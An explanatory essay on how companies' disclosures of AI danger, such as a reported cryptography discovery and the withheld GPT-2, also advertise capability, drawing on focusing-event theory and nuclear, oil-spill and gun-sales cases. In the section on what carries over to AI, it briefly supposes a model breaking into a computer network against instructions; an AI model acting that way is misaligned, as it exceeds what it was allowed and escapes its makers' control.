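# When demonstrations of AI danger double as advertisements of capability

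## How alarming events change policy, and why critics call them advertising

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often publish evidence that their own systems are dangerous. The evidence may be a laboratory test in which a model misbehaved, a report that criminals used a product, or an executive's public warning about where the technology is heading. Regulators learn from such an event that a system could do harm, while customers and investors learn how much it can do. A capability signal is what observers learn from an event about how powerful a system is, as distinct from how harmful it is, and an alarming event can provide a strong one. Political scientists have explained in some detail how disasters and scares lead to new laws, and critics of the technology industry have argued that talk of danger can serve as advertising.

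On December 2, 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", although the three bodies had jointly reported no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, said in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.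 The companies named no algorithm and wrote that the flaws had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public.

That statement gives officials reason to act, because a hostile government with similar software might learn to read protected traffic, and every network that relies on the affected methods needs new ones. An investor can conclude from the same statement that two companies own unreleased models good enough to find weaknesses in the mathematics that internet security relies on. Serazio (2026) points out in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that both companies are also considering trillion-dollar stock-market listings. The companies used restrained wording, but they had little need to boast because the NSA had already vouched for the importance of the findings.

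*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. The Rupture Brief reported that bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to near $44,700 on the day of the joint statement, then lost the gain by mid-afternoon. The rise may reflect relief among owners of bitcoin, whose signatures rely on mathematics that the companies neither included nor ruled out. It does not show whether anybody wanted to buy more AI.

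When does an alarm like this lead to binding rules, and when does it lead to customers, capital or voluntary commitments? An authority can enforce binding rules with penalties, but no authority can enforce a company's voluntary commitment as law. Governments have often settled for voluntary commitments.

### What makes an event a focusing event

The American political scientist John Kingdon argued in the 1980s that problems usually need a push before people in government attend to them, such as a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who has studied disasters and policy for three decades, thinks this account was too broad (Birkland 2018). He had already given a tighter definition in his 1997 book *After Disaster*, and most later research starts from it.

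Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that observers can reasonably call harmful or see as a sign of possible greater harm in the future. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time.

Agencies and the industries they oversee usually manage an issue among themselves, out of public view. The timing conditions matter because these groups cannot prepare an account of a sudden event in advance, or spread one before the public hears the news. The condition about place or community matters because people who can see that they are victims, or might be next, have a reason to organise.

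Slow-moving statistics, which political scientists call indicators, can lead to legislation too, but governments ignore many of them, and it often takes an interest group or an agency to turn a figure into a demand for action. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* gives the example of doctors who reported rising deaths from opioid addiction in the early 2000s. In AI, a model's rising score on a hacking test is an indicator, while a break-in by the same model would be an event.

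The cryptography announcement only partly meets Birkland's standard. It was rare, and it suggested greater future harm. But nobody has identified a victim, and Anthropic and OpenAI told the government before the public, then worked out with officials "what to disclose and when". Much of the alarming news about AI comes out in a similar way. A company runs a test, chooses a date and writes the first account of what happened. It would lose these advantages in a real accident. If Birkland is right about why suddenness and simultaneity matter, a disclosure the company controls should disturb the political agenda less than an equally serious accident.

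People concerned with AI risk have their own term, "warning shot", for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future risk visible. The concepts overlap without being the same. A laboratory finding can be a warning shot that hardly anyone outside the field hears about, in which case it focuses nothing. (Whether it is wise to wait for warning shots before legislating is a separate dispute.)

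Even an event with every feature on Birkland's list has no effect on policy unless someone makes use of it. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a survey of this research, describes how focusing events can mobilise people and groups around the policy failures they reveal, with effects that vary by period and policy field. Birkland's comparison in the 1990s included oil spills, which environmental groups were ready to use, and hurricanes, which had no comparable lobby. Birkland argues that an event helps advocates by supplying rhetorical devices that make their existing case more effective, but is more doubtful about the stronger idea that events reduce ambiguity and so lead governments to address the "real" problem.

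Companies can use this mechanism too. A company with a large lobbying staff is an organised group, and it can use an alarming event to ask for a government contract or export controls on a foreign rival as readily as a campaigner can use it to ask for a licensing law.

### Kingdon's three streams and the policy window

Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives an account of what happens next. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of 1972, a theory of how organisations make decisions when their goals are unclear. In that model, problems, solutions, participants and occasions for deciding exist independently and combine unpredictably, so it is normal for a solution to exist for years before anybody finds a problem to attach it to. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces how this model led to Kingdon's picture of three streams running through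 the political system at once.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should address, perhaps because of a major event or complaints about an existing programme. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and pressure groups draft and revise proposals, and the ones that survive tend to be technically workable and acceptable to the people they would affect. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and the balance of organised interests. Each stream moves at its own pace, so there may be no good bill ready when a terrible accident happens, and a good bill can go unused through several changes of government.

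A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, so that a large change can pass. Kingdon argued that policy entrepreneurs have to bring these three together. They are people who invest time and reputation in a proposal and wait for an occasion to push it. The occasion may pass quickly because the news moves on, a sympathetic minister loses office, or nobody has a workable draft. A window can also close because participants feel that they have dealt with the problem, whether or not they have. This is why voluntary commitments matter so much in the AI cases. A promise may satisfy officials for six months, and those may be the only months in which a law could have passed.

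The theory explains the public response to the cryptography findings rather well. NIST, the US standards agency, had already published post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. They rest on mathematics that the new weaknesses do not affect. Officials could therefore match the new problem to a finished proposal within a day, and they publicly called for faster migration to those standards. Anthropic and OpenAI strongly supported the call and brought their own migration forward to the first half of 2027. A rule about which models a company may build would have needed a text, an agency to enforce it and a majority in Congress, none of which the announcement supplied.

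An alarming event creates an opportunity to pass whatever policies are ready, so anyone who expects it to produce regulation of the thing that caused the alarm may be disappointed.

### The contest over what an event means

An event's size does not determine how people interpret it either. COVID-19 was about the largest focusing event imaginable, and *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes it as marked by a flood of information, misinformation and political polarisation.

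Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell studied this kind of struggle in *Crisis exploitation* (2009), which draws on fifteen cases. They define crisis framing as the contest over what an event means, who is to blame and what should follow, and they distinguish three positions people take.

Some people treat an alarming event as an unfortunate incident that calls for no change of course. This suits whoever was in charge, because if nothing was wrong, nobody needs to resign and no programme needs reform. Others accept that the event is grave but describe it as a threat to arrangements that were basically sound. Officeholders can benefit from this too, because the public rallies behind them, funding increases, and an outside cause gets the blame. Opposition parties and long-standing critics prefer to treat the crisis as an opportunity to argue that the arrangements themselves failed and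 that the people who designed them should be held responsible. They gain if the audience accepts that the cause lay inside the system.

So there are two separate arguments going on, one about how serious the event was and one about where it came from. An industry under pressure can give ground on the first and hold it on the second. There are ordinary reasons to do so. Flat denial becomes ruinous if worse evidence comes out later, and a firm that admits the gravity of a problem is more likely to be in the room when officials discuss the remedy. AI companies have a further reason. An oil company that plays down a spill loses nothing it would have liked to keep, whereas a company that plays down what its model did also plays down what its model can do. (The economics of this come later.)

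The joint statement on cryptography fits the threat position almost perfectly. It attributes the flaws to old mathematics, since they "have always existed", and implies that somebody else could find them, since "AI is advancing quickly, and American labs are not the only research labs". Its remedy is to take the steps that the NSA has laid out. All of this may well be true, and Anthropic and OpenAI also give a respectable reason for looking for the flaws, which is that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. But an accurate framing can still favour the party that offers it. Somebody who wanted to use the same facts as an opportunity for reform would start by asking who authorised private companies to build systems that can find such flaws, and on what conditions.

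### Criti-hype and the reply to it

Research on focusing events mostly assumes that alarm is bad for the industry concerned. The best-known reason to doubt this comes from *You're Doing It Wrong*, a 2021 essay by Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. Vinsel argued that entrepreneurs and their publicists make dramatic claims that AI, self-driving cars or blockchain will soon transform society, and that some critics keep the prediction of extraordinary change but replace the benefits with risks. Vinsel wrote that it is as if these critics take press releases from startups and "cover them with hellscapes", in a passage reproduced by Belshaw in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. Vinsel called the result criti-hype, which the essay defines as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

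Vinsel criticized university researchers as well as journalists. Since at least the 1990s, he argued, researchers had won substantial grants to study the social and moral aspects of one emerging technology after another, and many, though not all, had repeated or exaggerated the industry's claims. A large grant to study a technology's effects is easier to justify if the technology is expected to change everything.

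Belshaw cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg supposedly keeps selling to investors. Doctorow is referring to the exaggerated claim that Meta's technology is extremely good at making people buy things. Critics who warn that Meta can control minds accept that claim but treat it as bad news.

Vinsel returned to the subject in 2024. He argued, as NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises it, that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology study whatever is newest and most hyped, often before it is widely used or hurting anyone, and neglect the things that hurt people now. This complaint applies less to chatbots today than it would have in 2019.

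The meaning of "criti-hype" has since shifted. Vinsel applied it to critics, whom he portrayed mostly as dupes or opportunists giving the industry free publicity. Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which discusses Vinsel's essay, already put the companies themselves in that role. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull The Plug, defines criti-hype as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech" and accuses executives of doing this knowingly.

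Both versions depend on the claim being exaggerated. If a technology does what its promoters say, a critic who repeats their claims and adds a warning is well informed. Establishing criti-hype therefore requires checking what the system can do, not just who benefits or how excited the prose is.

Hagen Blix and Ingeborg Glimmer, writing from the left, think this checking is largely beside the point. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, they define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do something when it can't. Calling something hype is then a technical claim about feasibility, and they argue that many of the worst effects of AI do not depend on feasibility at all. They do not name Vinsel or respond directly to the 2021 essay, and they agree that there is plenty of hype and that rebutting false claims is important.

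Blix and Glimmer give the example of the US State Department, which has used AI to scan social media and revoke the visas of foreigners whose speech it dislikes. The software will flag the wrong people. But if the purpose is to deport more people and make people afraid to speak, errors don't defeat it, and unpredictable errors may even help, since everyone has to wonder who is next. Their other strong example is wages. An employer who says that AI will soon do your job is advertising to investors and corporate customers, and threatening you. The threat can hold down pay even if the software is mediocre, because firms often accept somewhat worse work at a much lower price. Blix and Glimmer compare this with cheap furniture and fast fashion, which spread without being as good as what they replaced.

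I would not extend the argument to every danger, because by its own logic it applies only where harm does not require competence.

Software can frighten visa holders even if it works poorly, but it endangers cryptography only if it can find flaws in cryptographic systems. Assessing dangers that depend on an ability in this way still requires finding out whether the software has it.

### Four claims that critics run together

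People who call an AI warning "marketing" may mean that the danger is false, that the speaker is insincere, that the warning helps sales, or that it prevents regulation. Any one of these claims can be true while the other three are false.

| Claim | How it could be true alone | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is false | An engineer misreads a test and reports it in good faith. Buyers shrug, and a regulator acts on the report. | Other researchers repeat the test. |
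| The warning is insincere | An executive announces a danger without believing in it. The danger turns out to be real, sales stay flat and a law passes. | Private messages, or conduct that contradicts the words. |
| The warning helps sales | A researcher honestly reports a real danger. Customers are impressed, and legislators pass a rule anyway. | Buyers' own reasons, or a comparison with similar firms that gave no warning. |
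| The warning prevents regulation | An honest warning about a real danger leads to a voluntary promise. Officials accept it and drop a bill, while sales stay flat. | Abandoned drafts, and officials' reasons for abandoning them. |

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is some evidence against the charge of insincerity. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, answers that a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, "intentional or not". The two don't really disagree, because Coxon is talking about motive and Serazio about effect.

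Serazio mostly infers the effect, reasoning that companies with enormous valuations need to be selling enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. This is plausible, but Serazio cites no buyer who reasoned this way. The television commercials Serazio describes make a different appeal, inviting viewers to let AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. If fear helps sell AI, it presumably works on investors and large organisations rather than on the people watching those commercials.

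Jones infers that the new alarms are self-promotion because earlier ones did not come true, but a person can be wrong and sincere. One of the forecasts Jones attacks is by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who gave a 10% chance of human extinction within roughly the next ten years. Humanity's survival until October 2026 is very weak evidence against that forecast. Jones has a stronger point in asking for the evidence behind the number.

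The same ambiguity appears in an argument about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic declined to release to the public. The podcaster Rob Wiblin saw the decision as a costly sacrifice, since the model might have pushed annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype* objects that this figure has no stated source, and that Anthropic might have been building excitement for an unready model before a stock-market listing. Wiblin's reading implies that the warning was sincere, while the objection raises the possibility that it was not. Neither settles whether the warning attracted money, since an investor might pay more for a company because its restraint looked genuine.

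The claim about regulation is the hardest to test because it requires judging what governments would have done without the warnings. In March 2023, Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter calling for an immediate moratorium on more powerful AI systems. There was no moratorium, and Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed. This is consistent with the theory that such warnings attract money and keep regulators away, but it is equally consistent with the letter having had little effect on either.

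## What accidents did for nuclear power, oil and gun sales

Nobody can observe how 2023 would have gone without the open letter, but nuclear power, oil and guns offer a longer record. Researchers have had decades to count the laws, cancellations and sales that followed alarming events in those industries. The size of the harm has been a poor guide to the response. A reactor accident with no detectable health effects led to many binding rules, while American state gun laws have often become no stricter after mass shootings, and in some states have become looser.

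### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, began at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, with a failure in the plant's secondary cooling system. The reactor shut itself down. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated it had closed. The plant had no gauge for the water level around the core, so the operators didn't realise cooling water was escaping. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

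The Three Mile Island accident exposed about two million people nearby to an average of 1 millirem of extra radiation, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem. The public still took the accident seriously. Some 140,000 people left the area, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

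The NRC tightened its requirements for plant design, operator training and emergency planning. It required plants to report significant events immediately. It also assigned each site at least two inspectors, who lived nearby and worked on nothing else, and stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. It could do this quickly because no reactor could run without its permission.

In December 1979 the industry created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and lets operators compare their safety records. INPO was voluntary and supplemented the new rules. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, now includes INPO in its flattering account of the accident, *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, which says industry and government responded "swiftly and decisively". The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit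 to protesters, who had learned enough engineering and law to challenge individual plants. It also describes how a Republican Congress attacked the stricter regulations in the 1990s.

Permit figures make it look as if the accident also sank the industry. The US Energy Information Administration's table *Nuclear Generating Units, 1955-2011* shows construction permits falling from 13 in 1978 to 2 in 1979, and then to zero in every year from 1980 to 2011.

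But permits come some time after orders, and orders had already dried up before the accident. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...?*, point out that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and that about 40% of all cancellations came before 1979. Growth in electricity demand had slowed from about 7% a year in the period up to the early 1970s to around 3%. Utilities like to keep 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, and by 1975 they had 35%. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident, which made it very expensive to borrow for a project that takes a decade to build. Costs rose and plants ran late in France, Germany and Britain too, without a comparable accident.

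The utilities' explanations fit this fairly well. EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counted 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982, or 45% of all nuclear capacity ever ordered. Utilities cited lower demand forecasts in about half the cases, trouble raising money in 44, and changing regulations in 37, though never as the only reason. The study warns that stated reasons can be self-serving, but utilities looking for someone to blame would presumably have cited regulation more often. New rules still did some damage by lengthening construction, which made the financing worse.

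Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet and held back innovation in nuclear physics. Taken literally, the first claim is wrong, because utilities finished many of the plants they had under way, and the number of operable reactors rose from 69 at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990. New construction did stop, though, and the accident may well have made a revival harder. Even Hultman and Koomey (2013) accept that safety fears drove public aversion to new plants. Three Mile Island is therefore strong evidence that a nearly harmless accident can lead to binding rules, but much weaker evidence that it can ruin an industry whose customers still want the product.

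### Chernobyl and Fukushima

On April 28, 1986, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected radiation from Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident only after the Swedes pressed for an explanation. No treaty required it to warn anyone.

Governments adopted two conventions on September 26, five months after the explosion. One obliges a country to notify others promptly of an accident whose radioactivity may cross a border. The other sets out how countries request and provide help. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) made this speed possible. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had both treaty drafters and reactor experts. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

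The conventions were also narrow. They cover what happens after an accident, and neither sets rules for building or running a reactor. Countries could agree quickly partly because the new duties required little of them until an accident happened. In 1989, plant operators copied INPO internationally by setting up a world association whose members review one another's plants. The NRC also strengthened its rules on emergency preparedness and radiation protection.

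In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan that received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl. The international response was an action plan from the International Atomic Energy Agency that encouraged but did not require countries to invite outside safety reviews.

One reason is that the easy treaties already existed. Japan already had a duty to notify, so the accident exposed no comparable gap there. It did show that no outside body could make a government fix an unsafe plant, but changing that would have meant giving foreigners a say over national energy policy and perhaps paying for expensive changes to old reactors. Switzerland still tried to change it by proposing an amendment to the main nuclear safety convention. The United States and Russia were among the opponents, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

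Geography also reduced the pressure. Chernobyl's fallout reached farms across Europe, whereas most of Fukushima's fell on Japan or blew out over the Pacific. Other governments could regard the accident as a Japanese failure, a reading that the chairman of the Japanese parliament's own inquiry encouraged in 2012 by calling it a disaster "Made in Japan". (The remark was meant as self-criticism, but it must have been convenient abroad.)

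Fukushima had a significant effect on law. Germany legislated in 2011 to close its reactors, and Japan replaced its nuclear regulator. Both decisions were binding, and both governments had full authority over the plants concerned.

### Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound on March 24, 1989, and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. Congress had been working on oil-spill liability since the mid-1970s, and a main obstacle was disagreement over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Birkland found in *After Disaster* that the spill broke this deadlock. Pictures of oil-soaked animals made the industry's position very hard to defend in public.

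The Oil Pollution Act passed both houses of Congress in August 1990 without a dissenting vote. It raised the limits on what a spiller must pay, left states free to be stricter, and required tankers to have double hulls, with older ships phased out by 2015. Early blame had fallen on the ship's captain, whom a jury later acquitted of operating the vessel while drunk. But Congress applied the double-hull rule to every tanker, presumably because a second hull helps prevent spills no matter who is in command.

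The Deepwater Horizon disaster led to a more deliberate argument about who was at fault. The rig, which was drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded on April 20, 2010, killing eleven workers, and the well leaked for 87 days. In June the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron and other large oil companies told a House subcommittee that they would not have drilled the well as BP had. If they were right, the problem was BP, and other companies did not need new restrictions. Democrats on the committee responded that the companies' spill-response plans were nearly identical, and that several discussed protecting walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico.

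BP's internal inquiry spread the causes of the spill among several firms, including the rig's owner and the contractor that cemented the well. *Strategic framing in the BP crisis* (Schultz et al., 2012) compared the company's press releases with British and American newspaper coverage and found that BP distanced itself from the cause of the spill and presented itself as the provider of the solution. A presidential commission instead concluded in January 2011 that the causes were systemic and lay in the practices of both industry and government.

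The executive branch also acted as if the problem went beyond BP. It halted deepwater drilling by every company from late May to October 2010, issued new rules on well design and safety management, and broke up the agency that both policed the industry and collected its royalties. The industry did much better in Congress. The House passed a broad drilling bill in July 2010, but the Senate never did, and the $75 million limit on damages from an offshore spill, set in 1990, stayed in the statute.

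It is hard to say how much of this was due to framing. "One bad company" is a useful argument for a senator who already wants to protect drilling jobs, but that senator might have voted the same way without it. BP had also capped the well by mid-July, and Republicans won the House in November. Blaming BP did not protect its competitors from regulators who already had power over them, but it may have helped against new legislation, where opponents only needed to prevent a vote.

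The commission recommended that the oil industry create its own version of INPO, independent of its lobbyists, but the industry created a safety centre within the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying organisation.

### Why gun sales rise after a mass shooting

Alarm about guns can help the gun industry. Healy (2017) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that mass shootings had been "very good for the gun business".

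The best-known example followed the murder of 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut on December 14, 2012. The United States has no national register of gun sales, so Levine and McKnight (2017), in *Firearms and accidental deaths*, used federal background checks as a substitute. They compared the months after the shooting with the usual level and estimated that Americans bought 3 million extra guns. Later sales did not systematically fall, as Pacific Standard's *Sandy Hook Claimed Many More Lives Than We Realize* notes, so buyers had not simply made planned purchases early.

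Levine and McKnight also estimated that greater exposure to guns caused about 60 additional accidental deaths, 20 of them among children. According to Wellesley College (2017), where both economists teach, they found that deaths rose more in states where sales had risen more. The estimate of deaths is more contentious than the one for sales. *The Science of Selling Gun Control* (2017), published by the gun lobby group NRA-ILA, attacks its methods, including the choice of years. In remarks reproduced by Security Magazine, the economists caution that they cannot tell how much the new guns contributed, because people may also have taken old ones out of storage.

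People might buy a gun after a massacre to defend themselves, which is called protective demand, or because they fear the government will soon ban it. It matters which reason dominates, because the first comes from the danger and the second from the expected response to it.

The timing of searches after Sandy Hook suggests that people wanted guns because they expected new restrictions, more than for protection. Google searches for "buy gun" surged as President Obama called for new laws, and returned to their old level after Congress voted the legislation down on April 17, 2013. The vote did not reduce the danger of a shooting, so people who wanted guns for protection had no reason to lose interest.

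*A Time-Series Analysis of Firearm Purchasing After Mass Shooting Events* (Liu and Wiebe, 2019) used a broader sample, all 124 shootings between November 1998 and April 2016 that injured or killed at least five people. Liu and Wiebe modelled the monthly number of background checks, allowing for trend and season, and looked for departures from the model's forecast. Purchases rose after 26 of the shootings and fell after 22. Some of these results are probably due to chance, because the study tested so many events with a fairly lenient statistical threshold. Most mass shootings evidently do not increase gun purchases, but heavily publicised ones are more likely to, at least for handguns.

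Liu and Wiebe included a few events that were not mass shootings, and these are useful for separating the motives.

| Event | Estimated extra background checks | Fear of attack? | Fear of new gun laws? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | 92,000 | Yes | No |
| Obama's election, November 2008 | 326,000 | No | Yes |
| Obama's re-election, November 2012 | 244,000 | No | Yes |
| Sandy Hook, December 2012 | 555,000 | Yes | Yes |
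| San Bernardino and Omaha shootings, December 2015 | 873,000 | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns are an interpretation, and the gun market was smaller in 2001, so the first figure looks weaker than it was. But each motive seems to raise sales on its own, and the largest rises came when both were present.

Studies of news coverage mostly support the regulatory motive. *Self-Protection versus Fear of Stricter Firearm Regulations* (Porfiri, Barak-Ventura and Ruiz Marín, 2020) applied transfer entropy to monthly data for 48 states from 1999 to 2017. Transfer entropy measures how much the past of one series improves predictions of another, beyond what the second series' own past provides. Newspaper coverage of gun control helped predict background checks, both in states with strict gun laws and in states with permissive ones. Neither the shootings nor coverage of them did so to a statistically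 significant degree. This is causation only in the sense of improved prediction, so a hidden factor could be driving both the coverage of gun control and the background checks.

Monthly data could also miss a brief rise in sales if frightened people buy guns the next day. Slote, Daley and colleagues (2025), in *How advocacy groups on Twitter and media coverage can drive US firearm acquisition*, therefore repeated the analysis with 2,923 days of data from 2012 to 2020 and a different statistical method. Coverage of gun laws still appeared to drive purchases, and coverage of mass shootings still did not. Coverage of ordinary violent crime also appeared to drive them, which suggests that people do buy guns for protection and that the monthly data had missed this. Tweets about guns by organisations that oppose gun regulation appeared to have the same effect, and these groups have an incentive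 to tell their followers that a ban is coming.

Local evidence also suggests that people buy guns for protection. Porfiri and colleagues cite earlier research in which gun purchases around San Bernardino, California, rose by 50% after the distant Sandy Hook shooting and by 85% after the shooting in San Bernardino. Surveys have been less helpful. *The impact of the Orlando mass shooting on fear of victimization* found no significant increase in intention to buy a gun among either gun owners or non-owners surveyed before and after the 2016 massacre. The buyers may be too few for a general survey to detect.

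Investors reacted differently from customers. *Traders, guns, and money* (Gopal and Greenwood, 2017) is an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return expected from the wider market. It covers Smith & Wesson and Sturm Ruger, the two listed American gun makers, around 93 mass shootings between 2009 and 2013. Over the days after a shooting, their shares lost about 0.2% to 0.5% a day relative to expectations, even though shootings were known to increase sales. Shareholders plausibly gave more weight to the risk of regulation than to a few months of higher sales. The effect was concentrated in 2009 and 2010 and then disappeared, perhaps because investors had noticed that the regulation never arrived. Two companies are a small sample, but the result suggests that sales and investor opinion should be measured separately, because one can rise while the other falls.

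Levine concluded in an interview with WGBH (2017) that gun control has to pass to do any good, because a proposal that politicians only debate increases gun sales without bringing any of the benefits.

### State gun laws after mass shootings

State legislatures respond to mass shootings, though not always in the direction an outsider would expect. *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 enacted laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014. It compares each state before and after a mass shooting with the other states over the same period, which controls for permanent differences between states and for changes that affect the whole country. The comparison works because the timing of a shooting is close to random and nothing in the legislative record predicted the next one.

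A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills in the state where it happened by about 15% over the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. One death in a mass shooting had about the same effect on the number of bills as 125 deaths in separate gun homicides, although that estimate is imprecise. So far, this is what the theory of focusing events would predict.

Luca and colleagues hired eight people to read summaries of enacted laws and judge whether each one loosened or tightened gun restrictions, without knowing the state, the year or the purpose of the study. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening restrictions rose by 115% in the year after a mass shooting. Mass shootings had no significant effect on the number of laws tightening restrictions under either party, except when ten or more people died, after which both parties tightened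 the law. That exception rests on only eleven cases, each covering one state in one year.

Pairs of readers disagreed about nearly half of the laws, so the results on direction come from the 37% that both readers classified as clearly tightening or clearly loosening. Because the study compares states with one another, it also cannot detect whether a shooting such as Sandy Hook changed laws in every state.

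The loosening makes more sense if one accepts the legislators' view that armed citizens stop gunmen. People who hold that view see a school massacre as a sign that too few citizens there were armed. Florida both tightened and loosened its gun laws after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in 2018. Within weeks, its Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle, and the following year it allowed teachers to carry guns in class.

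### What carries over to AI

The lesson about existing legal powers probably applies best to AI. The NRC could suspend licensing and the Interior Department could suspend drilling because companies already needed their permission. American developers need no operating licence for an AI model, so a similar pause after an equally alarming AI incident would require a new law or the developers' cooperation. A legislature that sees Chinese competition as the main danger may instead respond to an AI scare by making it easier for American companies to build.

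The rush to buy guns ahead of a ban carries over to AI only in part. A gun is durable, and its owner can usually hope to keep it when the law changes. A subscription to a model that runs on a company's computers may be worthless the day a ban takes effect, so there is much less reason to hurry. Chips and downloadable models are more like guns, since a buyer can stockpile them.

The largest difference between these accidents and some AI incidents is what they reveal about the product. Three Mile Island did not show prospective buyers that reactors could do more than they had thought, and an oil spill does not make a tanker look more capable. A mass shooting does show a weapon working, but buyers already knew what guns do, so those who bought more afterward must have had some other motive. Some AI incidents are plain failures like the stuck valve at Three Mile Island, such as a chatbot giving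 dangerous medical advice. But a model that breaks into a computer network against instructions shows both that its makers cannot fully control it and that it is capable of such a break-in.

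## GPT-2: the text generator OpenAI held back in 2019

An AI company can also warn of danger when nothing has gone wrong. On February 14, 2019, OpenAI, then a fairly obscure non-profit laboratory, announced a text generator called GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version because people might misuse it. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* described this as the first known case of a major research organisation citing safety as its reason for keeping AI work secret.

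GPT-2 is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. The best-known sample is a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, with quotations from an invented biologist. That story took ten attempts, according to Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), and OpenAI acknowledged that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

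GPT-2 was still a large advance. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, recalled searching the output of an earlier dialogue system in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. Lowe, a doctoral student who had interned at OpenAI, was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about unicorns.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use GPT-2 to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate spam, phishing and abusive or fake posts on social media. OpenAI published a research paper, some code for generating text, and a smaller model with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, the parameter values needed to run it.

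The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped to give the field time to discuss when to publish such work. It also suggested that governments monitor the spread and effects of AI more systematically.

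OpenAI's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", although Cockburn's headline in *The Independent* attributed it to the model's creators. OpenAI later explained that it did not know GPT-2 to be dangerous but was not sure it was safe, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general. The Next Web, which reported this explanation, put much of the blame for the headlines on OpenAI. The company had briefed selected journalists under embargo with an email that was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI systems.

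### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again within six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each before deciding on the next. It also shared the unreleased versions with outside researchers.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
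| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University researchers, who asked about 200 people per model how credible they found its text. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the better GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the program's output.

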